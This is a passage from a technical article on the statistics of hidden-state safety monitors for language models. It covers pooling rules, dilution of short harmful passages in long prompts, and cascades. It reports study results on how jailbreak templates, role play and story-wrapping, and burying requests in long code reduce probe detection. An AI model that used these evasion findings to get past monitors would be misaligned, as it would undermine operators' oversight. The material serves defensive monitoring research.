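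One test of the method used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online posts, to distinguish posts about hockey from posts about medicine. Each observation was a single word from a vocabulary of 1,000. An uncompressed word carries 5.80 nats of information and contributes 0.158 nats to the exponent. A word compressed to 1 nat (17% of the original) contributes 0.142 nats (90%), so the compressed classifier needs about 11% more words to reach the same error. At 4% of the original information, 47% of the exponent remains.

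The usual alternative is the information bottleneck, which keeps as much information as possible about the label. Tang and Han compared it with the Chernoff bottleneck on an artificial source with four possible values, one of them 145 times more probable under P1. With a tight limit on information, both methods reduced each observation to little more than an alarm or no alarm. The Chernoff bottleneck raised the alarm only for that value. The information bottleneck raised it more often and for other values as well, so its alarm was only 2.8 to 4.6 times more probable under P1. The information bottleneck gave the lower error until there were between 4 and 24 observations, depending on the limit. After that, the Chernoff bottleneck did better, needing 18–25% fewer observations to reach the same error.

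This is a warning to anyone who picks a layer based on single-observation scores and then runs the monitor over long sequences, but it is less useful as a procedure for choosing a layer. The method needs a finite list of possible values with known probabilities, so a builder would have to apply it to something like binned probe scores rather than the hidden states themselves.

### Small numbers of observations

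A Stein exponent describes how quickly the miss rate falls as the number of observations n grows, but the actual miss rate at a given n can be far from the value the exponent alone gives. At the narrow layer, that value is exp(−10), or 0.005%, after five observations, while the actual miss rate is 1.6% with false alarms limited to 1%.

Most of the discrepancy comes from a term that Volker Strassen added to the lemma:

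ln(miss rate) ≈ −n·D(P0‖P1) + z·√(nV)

Here V is the variance of the log likelihood ratio in benign cases, and z depends on the false-alarm limit (2.33 for a limit of 1%). Smaller terms follow, the largest of which is −½ ln n. The correction arises because the average log likelihood ratio varies around D(P0‖P1) from one benign case to another, and at a 1% limit the monitor's threshold must be low enough for 99% of benign cases to pass. At the narrow layer, V is 4. After five observations, the correction is 10.4 and the main term is 10, so the exponent is almost no use to the builder. After 100 observations, the correction is 47 and the main term is 200.

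The variance can also change the ranking. The wide layer has the smaller D(P0‖P1), but its variance V is only 0.44. The table gives the lowest possible miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Independent observations | Wide layer | Narrow layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 27% | 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

A builder who chose by D(P0‖P1) would get the better layer from the third observation onwards and the worse one before that.

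The law of large numbers doesn't help when there is only a single observation. The false-alarm limit, which doesn't affect the exponent, then has a large effect on the miss rate. The wide layer misses 33% of harmful cases at a limit of 10%, 50% at 1%, and 62% at 0.1%. A monitor that averages a prompt's hidden states into one vector and makes one decision has only one observation, however long the prompt is. Its builder needs the distribution of that average and can't use the exponent for single tokens instead.

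### What counts as an observation

The lemma needs observations that are independent once we know whether the case is benign or harmful. A monitor offers several candidates for n.

Tokens are the most plentiful observations. A 1,000-token prompt would give n = 1,000, but attention mixes information between tokens, and they all come from the same text. A conversation has fewer turns than tokens, and the turns still share a user and a subject.

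Requests from one account are more promising as repeated observations, especially if they come from separate conversations, but they have to differ. If a user sends the same prompt ten times, the model computes the same hidden states each time, apart from rounding errors, so the monitor still has only one observation. A user with harmful aims may also send mostly harmless requests, in which case the observations don't all come from P1.

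Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, faced the same question when checking from text alone whether a reseller of language model access was supplying the advertised model. Their method asks the service for random numbers, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. The symbols within one response depend on each other, but separate calls are independent, so the researchers counted calls rather than symbols. Across 17 commercial and open models, identification accuracy rose from 68% with one call to 98% with 32. Asking for longer responses had no consistent effect.

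**Batches** of traffic from many users come closest to independence, but an alarm then applies to the batch as a whole.

### Dependent tokens

Even a small correlation between tokens is enough to stop the miss rate from falling exponentially with the number of tokens. Suppose each token's score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.5 higher in harmful cases than in harmless ones. If the tokens were independent, 100 of them would separate the two classes by 0.5 × √100, or 5 standard deviations, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 99.6% of harmful cases.

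Now suppose that the scores of any two tokens in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. With n tokens, a per-token distance δ and a correlation r, the total distance is

δ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 tokens, the distance is 1.5 and the detection rate is 21%. As n grows, the distance approaches δ/√r, or about 1.6, and the detection rate approaches 23%. A conversation of any length therefore provides no more evidence than ten independent tokens. Adding up the KL divergences of the 100 tokens would give 12.5 nats, but the true total is 1.1.

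This kind of correlation arises when something about the conversation, such as its language, subject or style, raises or lowers all of its scores together. Averaging over tokens reduces the noise specific to each token but not the noise they share.

Tang and Han ran an experiment on real text. When they drew words at random from all the test posts on a topic, the error fell exponentially with the number of words, at a rate within about 10% of the predicted one for most levels of compression. When they drew the words from a single post, which is the actual task, the error levelled off near 2%. Each post has its own vocabulary, and drawing more words from the same post can't correct for an unusual one. The uncompressed classifier's error levelled off at the same point, so compression wasn't the cause.

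Correlation that fades as tokens get further apart does much less harm. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring tokens and halves with each further token, the total distance is 2.9 after 100 tokens and 5.8 after 400, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of tokens. How far the correlation extends therefore matters more to the builder than how strong it is between neighbours.

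Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, study a case where the dependence fades. They model each token embedding in a response as a linear function of the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, with one function for correct responses and another for hallucinated ones. Their classifier checks which function predicts the sequence better. They prove that if both systems are stable, so that the effect of old noise dies away, the classifier's error falls exponentially with length and the separation of its scores grows with the square root of length. Measurements on hallucinated responses with embeddings from Qwen, Mistral and Llama-3 followed the square-root curve. But the proof assumes that all responses in a class follow the same system. If each response had a lasting offset of its own, the separation would again have a ceiling.

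Dependence between observations can also help detection. Akrout and Wilson show that two systems can have very different dynamics and still produce almost the same distribution of single tokens. A classifier that uses only single tokens then performs close to chance, while one that uses their order can do well.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two dependent positions carry more evidence together than they do when counted separately. Under one distribution, a pair of binary symbols is either 00 or 11, with equal probability. Under the other, the symbols are independent, and each is 0 with probability 0.9. The Chernoff information of one symbol is 0.112 nats, so the sum for two is 0.225. The pair has 0.347 nats, because a mismatched pair rules out the first distribution. In the example with correlated noise, the joint value was less than the sum. Chernoff information therefore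 isn't additive over dependent positions, and the sum can be too low or too high.

The KL divergence for a sequence is the sum of one term per token, provided that each term is conditioned on the earlier tokens. In the same example, the first symbol contributes 0.51 nats and the second, given the first, contributes 1.20, for a total of 1.71 for the pair. To use this on hidden states, a builder would need to estimate how each token's state depends on all the previous ones in both classes, which is far harder than estimating a distribution for single tokens.

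### Testing a batch of traffic

Monitoring prompts in batches fits the theory more closely. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes adding batch monitoring to monitors that check one prompt at a time, since attackers can get past even the strongest of those by automatically trying many variations. The method uses a two-sample test to check whether the hidden states of incoming prompts are distributed differently from those of a reference set known to contain no attacks. Calibration controls the test's false alarm rate. The method also returns the features of the hidden states that account for the difference.

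On a dataset of Llama 3 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training), the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated jailbreaks that wrap the request in an elaborate set-up from those that ask directly.

Prompts from different users are close to independent, and n can run into the thousands, so errors can fall roughly as the theory predicts. However, the test has no examples of attacks, so it can't compute a likelihood ratio and may not reach the limit set by the exponent. P1 is also a family of possible attacks. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends the lemma to cases where both the benign and the harmful hypothesis are families of distributions. A test that must work against every member of a family can't have a better exponent than it would against the hardest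 member to detect.

The second complication is dilution, since most prompts in the batch are benign even during an attack. If a share ε is harmful, the batch comes from a mixture, (1 − ε)P0 + εP1, which may be very close to P0. Zhang and colleagues analyse this mixture for a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model on some calls, and the same mathematics applies here. If harmful prompts sometimes produce a value that benign ones almost never do, the number of observations needed grows like 1/ε. Otherwise, it grows like 1/ε². In their diagnostic test on commercial models, the number of calls needed grew roughly like 1/ε, from about 8 when the substitute answered 40% of calls to 64 when it answered 5%.

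The two cases differ greatly when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and the operator wants both error rates at 1%. If harmful scores average two standard deviations above benign ones, a test on the batch's average score needs about 54,000 prompts. If half the harmful prompts produce a distinctive value, about 920 prompts are enough, as long as fewer than one benign prompt in 92,000 also produces it.

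## Combining evidence across tokens and layers

A monitor that evaluates one conversation at a time has to reduce the hidden states of a single text to one score, without evidence from thousands of independent prompts. The best method depends on how many tokens carry evidence and whether those tokens are close together.

### When every token carries evidence

Let h_t be the hidden state of token t in a text of n tokens, and let s_t = w·h_t + b be a linear probe's score for it. If the tokens were independent within each class, the likelihood ratio of the text would be the product of the tokens' ratios, so its logarithm would be a sum:

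ln L = Σ ln( p1(h_t) / p0(h_t) )

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best monitor flags a text when the sum of its per-token log-likelihood ratios is high enough. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, each term is a linear function of the representation h_t. A linear probe averaged over all tokens then computes this sum divided by the number of tokens, so it is optimal when all texts have the same length. It is not quite optimal when lengths vary, because the same average is ten times as much evidence over 2,000 tokens as over 200, and averaging discards that difference.

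Suppose every token in a 10,000-token text scores 0.05 standard deviations higher in harmful cases. The mean score over the whole text then separates harmful from harmless cases by 5 standard deviations, while the mean over a ten-token window separates them by only 0.16.

Most tokens in a harmful text may be perfectly ordinary, though. If the harmful passage fills T consecutive tokens at an unknown place, the likelihood ratio is an average over the m possible places:

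L = (1/m) Σ exp(S_i)

Here S_i is the sum of the log likelihood ratios in the window that starts at token i. The exponential makes the largest S_i dominate, so a monitor that uses only the window with the largest sum is close to optimal.

### Ten harmful tokens in ten thousand

Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains ten consecutive harmful tokens, each scoring 2 standard deviations above the benign average. In units of the token-level standard deviation, the ten tokens raise the prompt's mean score by 0.002, and the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. The shift is therefore 0.2 standard deviations of the mean, and a monitor that reads the mean with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 1.7% of such prompts.

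The average over the right ten-token window has a distance of 2 × √10, or 6.3. The position of that window is unknown, so the monitor has to compare about 10,000 windows, and some benign ones score high by chance. The highest of m benign scores is roughly √(2 ln m), or 4.3 here, so searching requires a higher threshold than checking one known window. A threshold of about 4.75 holds false alarms at 1% and catches at least 94% of the harmful prompts.

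The table gives each pooling rule's formula and the distance it achieves in this example. The last three rules involve a search, so their distances have to exceed the penalty.

| Pooling rule | Score | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_n | 0, unless the passage comes last |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s_t | 0.2 |
| Softmax | Σ a_t·s_t, with a_t proportional to exp(s_t/φ) | 0.3 for φ = 5 |
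| Attention | Σ a_t·(v·h_t), with a_t proportional to exp(q·h_t) | Depends on the learned vector q |
| Maximum | Highest s_t | 2 for each harmful token |
| Moving average | Highest m_t, where m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1) | 3.5 for α = 0.5; 5.7 for α = 0.1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average of s_t over any T consecutive tokens | 6.3 for T = 10; 3.2 for T = 40 |

The maximum does little better than the mean here. A single harmful token rarely scores above the highest of 10,000 benign ones, so the monitor catches about 4% of the harmful prompts. If the window is four times too wide, the signal also falls below the penalty. The moving average, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed for long texts, is a window whose weights decrease gradually. With α = 0.5 it is as noisy as an average of three tokens, and with α = 0.1 as an average of 19.

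Attention can in principle pick out the harmful tokens wherever they are, but its weights must sum to 1. For ten harmful tokens in a text of 10,000 to receive half of the total weight, their attention scores q·h_t must be 6.9 higher than those of the other tokens. For ten in 900,000, the gap must be 11.4. Training a probe on short texts does not require it to learn a gap this large.

Scanning also relies on the harmful tokens being adjacent. If each token were harmful with probability 0.001, independently of its neighbours, no rule could catch more than about 9% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures all assume independent tokens, so for real text they are a guide to how the rules rank but don't predict how well each will perform.

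### What the last token loses

Attention can carry information from the whole prompt to its last token, so a monitor that reads only that token might escape dilution. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that reads the last prompt token and triggers a refusal if it detects a harmful request. The probes detected about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates, such as role play, detection fell to 72.2% on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo3.

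SafeSwitch probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers. Widening this to 1,024 didn't reliably improve detection, which became 78.0%, 87.6% and 55.7%. The average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign training prompts lay almost entirely (96–98% of its squared length) in directions the original probes didn't use.

Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the prompt. In every missed jailbreak where the original request could be located, the probe fired on that request. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probe fired somewhere in every prompt. Taking the maximum score over tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Llama, the XSTest prompts averaged 0.229 at the last token, while their maximum scores averaged 0.998. When a probe is trained only on the hidden states of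 last tokens, its scores at other positions need not track the likelihood ratio.

A model of the whole sequence did much better. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. Such a model treats a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which produces its own typical vectors. The score is

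s = (1/n) · [ ln p_harm(h_1 … h_n) − ln p_benign(h_1 … h_n) ]

This is the log likelihood ratio again, divided by length, with some allowance for dependence between tokens.

| Model | Jailbreaks detected, last token | Jailbreaks detected, sequence model | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
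| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Both kinds of error fell, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement. But XSTest contains no harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the sequence model may be reacting partly to the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, and leaves tests with jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

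### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because the hidden states of long prompts didn't fit in their processors' memory.

The test data had nine sets. Four were benign: short coding prompts from ordinary users, such prompts padded with code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, short security questions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations about security that never turn malicious. Five contained attacks: short attacks, attacks buried in long code, conversations that escalate over several turns, short attacks modified with known jailbreaks, and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start,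 at the end or just before the last repository.

To compare methods on one number, the researchers used a weighted error. The formula in the paper applies the weights to each test set, but the published results match a version that averages within each kind of set first:

weighted error = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57

F is the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of ordinary prompts, M is the average miss rate on the five attack sets, and H is the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of benign security questions. F has a heavy weight because attacks are rare in real traffic. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using the same kind of weighted error on separate validation data, which contained only short prompts.

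The mean and moving-average probes in the table are linear, and the others first pass each hidden state through a small neural network. MultiMax finds the highest token score for each of several learned directions and sums these maxima. The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text. All figures are percentages.

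| Test set | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 0.7 |
| Security questions, short | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 4.70 | 6.71 | 5.37 | 14.09 |
| Security questions, multi-turn | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 6.56 | 19.67 |
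| *Misses* | | | | | | | |
| Attacks, short | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 15.31 | 8.58 | 9.74 | 8.58 |
| Attacks, long | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 30.50 | 26.25 | 32.05 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 5.17 | 2.41 | 11.28 | 8.74 |
| Attacks in stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 44.78 | 42.46 | 27.61 | 20.65 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 2.04 |

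The results on long attacks closely match the dilution example. The mean probe misses 99.13% of these attacks, while the rolling attention probe misses 3.03%. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raises no false alarms on long ordinary prompts but misses 87.88% of the long attacks, as one would expect if its weight on the harmful tokens had shrunk. This contradicts their statement that attention over-triggers on long texts.

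The search penalty also appears in false-alarm rates on ordinary prompts, which rise from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.76% on long ones for MultiMax, and from 1.01% to 13.55% for the moving average. The highest of 1,000 benign values is roughly 3.7 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 900,000 is roughly 5.2, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. A builder who uses any searching rule should raise the threshold with prompt length, or at least set it on texts as long as the longest the monitor will read.

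No method is best on every set. The moving average catches the most multi-turn attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The attention probe does well on everything except long, multi-turn and story attacks. The weighted error obscures much of this because a single attack set contributes only 1/57 of its miss rate. If the attention probe had missed 3.03% of the long attacks instead of 87.88%, its weighted error would have fallen from 3.53% to 2.04%, level with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator whose users can submit long prompts should look at the miss rate on long attacks before the weighted error.

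Training on long prompts also solves the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The rolling attention probe performed nearly as well without training on long prompts. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, and in resampling tests the rolling attention probe beat the mean, moving-average, plain attention and MultiMax probes more than 99% of the time. It beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so the tests don't show which of the two is better.

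### Training on windows

Monitoring a model's answer as it appears is also difficult because the probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained such a probe to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the window's average and τ is a constant they set to 1. Positions with low averages then add almost nothing to the loss,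 so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. A high average in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human red-teamers, the windows and the weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. In deployment, a moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number between tokens.

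This training still favours the most suspicious part of a text, which in biology or chemistry is often just technical vocabulary. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) instead trained the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty, applied only to harmless exchanges, for uneven scores among the windows that look suspicious. On biology data, the probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms was 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes.

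The windows overlap, so one very high token raises 16 of them and could fill all eight places by itself. The rule therefore doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the text, though it does dilute the effect of a brief run of high scores. Its advantage also depends on the target. The biology and chemistry exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, which average about 300, He and colleagues found that their probe did slightly worse than the best simpler probe.

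### Reading several layers

As with tokens, a monitor's designer must choose how to combine evidence across layers. The simplest way to do this without discarding information is to join the hidden states of all layers into one vector and train a linear probe on it, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* does. Using every layer gave the lowest share of successful attacks, about 1.4%, and every reduction in the number of layers raised it. The extra computation is negligible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. But an all-layer probe has more weights to fit, which for Llama-3.3-70B would mean 655,360 instead of the 8,192 in a single-layer probe.

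A smaller alternative learns which parts of the token-by-layer grid to use. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) pool the tokens within each layer, pool the resulting layer summaries, and then apply a linear classifier. They compare three pooling methods, each used at both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum. A scoring gate weights each token or layer summary x in proportion to exp(tanh(w·x)). Multi-head attention compares all of them with one another before pooling.

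The table gives their results on Llama-3.2-3B. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, and WildGuardMix combines several sources of harmful and harmless prompts, including jailbreaks.

| Pooling | Trainable parameters | ToxicChat F1 | WildGuardMix F1 | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
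|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

The order was the same on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads rather than to its size. The comparison can't establish this because the probe's parameter count also rises more than 10,000-fold down the table. Processing a prompt took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with the scoring gate and 40 with multi-head attention. Running a separate guard model first raised the total to between 88 and 123 milliseconds.

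The learned layer weights suggest that using a single layer would lose information. The scoring gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for prompts it classified as toxic, but used mostly the last two layers for those it classified as harmless. However, the gate can't concentrate its weight very much, because tanh keeps scores between −1 and 1, so no item can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. Ten harmful tokens in 10,000 would therefore receive at most 0.7% of the total weight. This limit would be a problem for long documents, but it isn't for short chat messages.

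The builder can also choose what to read within each layer. Most probes use the residual stream, the running total of all updates. He et al. compared it with the outputs of the attention step and the MLP. On chemistry data, the MLP outputs were better on all three models, by 6.6 to 12 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. On biology data, the attention outputs were best for two models and the MLP outputs for the third. The residual stream was never the best, so ranking layers by the residual stream alone may miss the best candidates.

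### Spending more computation on doubtful cases

Since most prompts are easy to classify, a monitor can run a cheap probe on every prompt and an expensive classifier only on the hard ones. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The monitor passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best arrangement deferred about 8% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the ranking of these systems is uncertain. Deferring more prompts than the optimum raised the error, apparently because the probe was more accurate than Flash on prompts where it was very confident.

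Because nearly all traffic is benign, the computation such a cascade needs is roughly the first stage's false-alarm rate times the computation the second stage needs. In Anthropic's production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation. The second stage never receives attacks that the probe misses, so the builder should compare representations by their detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 5% rather than 0.1%.

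Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build the cascade into the probe. Their classifier is a polynomial in z, the average of the hidden states over all tokens:

P(z) = w0 + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr · (u_kr·z)^k

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The sum over k adds terms of degree 2 to 5, each built from 64 learned directions u_kr. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so the probe still works if the monitor stops early. For each prompt, the monitor computes the linear score, then adds higher-degree terms one at a time for as long as the result is uncertain.

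If two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the log likelihood ratio is quadratic, so second-degree terms can use differences in spread that a linear probe misses. But if the spread differs only slightly in each of thousands of coordinates, 64 directions miss most of the difference. In the earlier example with 8,192 coordinates, they would recover less than 1% of the Bhattacharyya distance.

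On WildGuardMix, the full polynomial raised F1 modestly, from 88.03 to 88.86 on Gemma 3 27B, from 86.70 to 88.05 on gpt-oss-20b, from 83.24 to 84.48 on Llama-3.2-3B, and from 85.53 to 85.57 on Qwen3-30B. Oldfield and colleagues found that stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Because the polynomial comes after the averaging, it can't recover a short passage that the average has diluted.

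### The best addition to an existing monitor

When the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the larger classifier, it combines both scores in a weighted sum, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In tests on the red-teaming data, the probe combined with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone. It also did better than the Haiku-based classifier combined with a smaller external one, a pair that costs more to run. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used for evaluation, so the results somewhat overstate how well every pair performs, but the best pair did almost as well with equal weights.

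Cunningham and colleagues attribute the result to the probe making more independent mistakes. Across jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other, even though all three learned from similar training data.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an existing monitor and a candidate probe produce Gaussian scores with distances d1 and d2 between the classes, and that the two scores have a correlation of r within each class. The best weighted sum has a distance D, given by

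D² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the existing monitor has a distance of 2 and therefore detects 37% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Candidate A has the same distance, but its correlation with the monitor is 0.9, so adding it raises the distance only to 2.05 and detection to 39%. Candidate B has a distance of 1.5 and detects only 20% on its own, but because its correlation with the monitor is 0.2, adding it raises the distance to 2.29 and detection to 49%.

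The best single representation may therefore not be the best one to add to an existing monitor. If the builder scores each candidate separately, using its P0 and P1, A ranks first. To find B, the builder has to run the existing monitor on the same labelled cases and measure what each candidate adds beyond the monitor's score. For KL divergence, this is the conditional divergence of the representation given that score.

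The same calculation applies to layers. The hidden states at two neighbouring layers differ by one update to the same running total, so if the second-best layer is next to the best one, adding it may help very little. A weaker layer further away may add more.

Adding even a poor monitor can help. McKenzie and colleagues took the conversations whose probe scores ranked nearest the middle, sent them to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This improved on the probe even when the language model was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which on its own did worse than the probe. Anthropic's correlations, however, come only from jailbreak attempts, so they don't measure whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on different harmless requests. With refusals limited to 0.1% of traffic, overlap in false alarms affects the value of the combination as much as the correlation on jailbreak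 attempts does.

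## ROC curves at low false-alarm rates

Total variation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient each reduce a representation to one number, but operators differ in how many false alarms they can accept. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Safety monitors usually have to operate at the far left of this plot, at false-alarm rates of 1% or well below. That region has almost no effect on the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the usual summary of the curve.

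### What the curve contains

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio never falls below that of any other score computed from the same representation (Reid and Williamson, 2009, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*).

In the earlier three-value example, the best curve has four corners. The monitor can flag nothing, flag C (1% false alarms, 30% detection), flag B and C (10% and 70%), or flag everything. Straight lines join the corners because a monitor can flag a random fraction of the cases with a given value. The slopes of the three lines are 30, 4.4 and 0.33, which are the likelihood ratios of C, B and A. In general, the slope at any point is the threshold c that the likelihood-ratio test uses there. The curve gets flatter from left to right because the test flags the values with the highest ratios first.

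The ROC curve's height above the diagonal is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so its maximum is the total variation distance. For B and C, this maximum is 0.60 and occurs at the corner.

The best ROC curve also determines the other measures, because, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) proves, the curve determines the distribution of the likelihood ratio in both classes. For example, D(P0‖P1) is the average of −ln(slope) along the false-alarm axis, so the Stein exponent for many independent observations can be calculated from the curve for a single observation.

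A single divergence constrains the curve much less. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) studies the limits that such measures place on the best possible ROC curve. For the Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ, every monitor must satisfy

√(FPR·TPR) + √((1 − FPR)(1 − TPR)) ≥ ρ

Two Gaussians with equal spreads and means two standard deviations apart have a ρ of 0.61. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this value of ρ limits the detection rate to at most 66%, but the best possible monitor achieves only 14%.

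To compare representations, let π be the share of cases that are harmful and β(α) the height of the best curve at false-alarm rate α. The lowest possible error rate is

min over α of (1 − π)·α + π·(1 − β(α))

The error rate is lowest at the point on the ROC curve where the slope is (1 − π)/π. If false alarms and misses have different losses, the slope at the best point is (1 − π)/π times the ratio of the false-alarm loss to the miss loss. Reid and Williamson also give the inverse formula, which recovers the curve from the lowest error rates at all values of π. One representation is therefore at least as good as another for every prior π and every pair of losses if and only if its curve is nowhere below the other's.

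If two representations' ROC curves cross, each representation is better for some operators, so no single number can rank them for everyone. The curves of Representations A and B cross because A detects half of all harmful cases with no false alarms, where B detects none, but B has the lower equal-prior error.

### Gaussian scores and d′

Suppose that a probe's scores follow N(0,1) in benign cases and N(d′,1) in harmful ones. The distance d′ ("d-prime") is the standard measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, and it is the same as the distance d in earlier examples. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ,

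d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

A monitor that detects 37% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and one that detects 64% at a 5% rate both have a d′ of 2. They separate the classes equally well and differ only in their threshold, known in signal detection theory as the criterion.

Accuracy depends on both a detector's sensitivity and its threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested when language models choose to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases. Similarly, a builder who compares layers at a fixed probe output of 0.5 can end up preferring a layer only because that threshold happens to suit it on the test data.

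Language models used as monitors can also shift their criterion when shown irrelevant material. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check recommendations, some of which came with an account of how carefully the assistant had verified them. As these accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Detection stayed above 99% across all five models, so a test that measured only detection would have missed the change.

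AUROC follows directly from d′. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is Gaussian with mean d′ and variance 2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

If harmful scores instead follow N(μ,σ²), the variance of the difference is 1 + σ², and

AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

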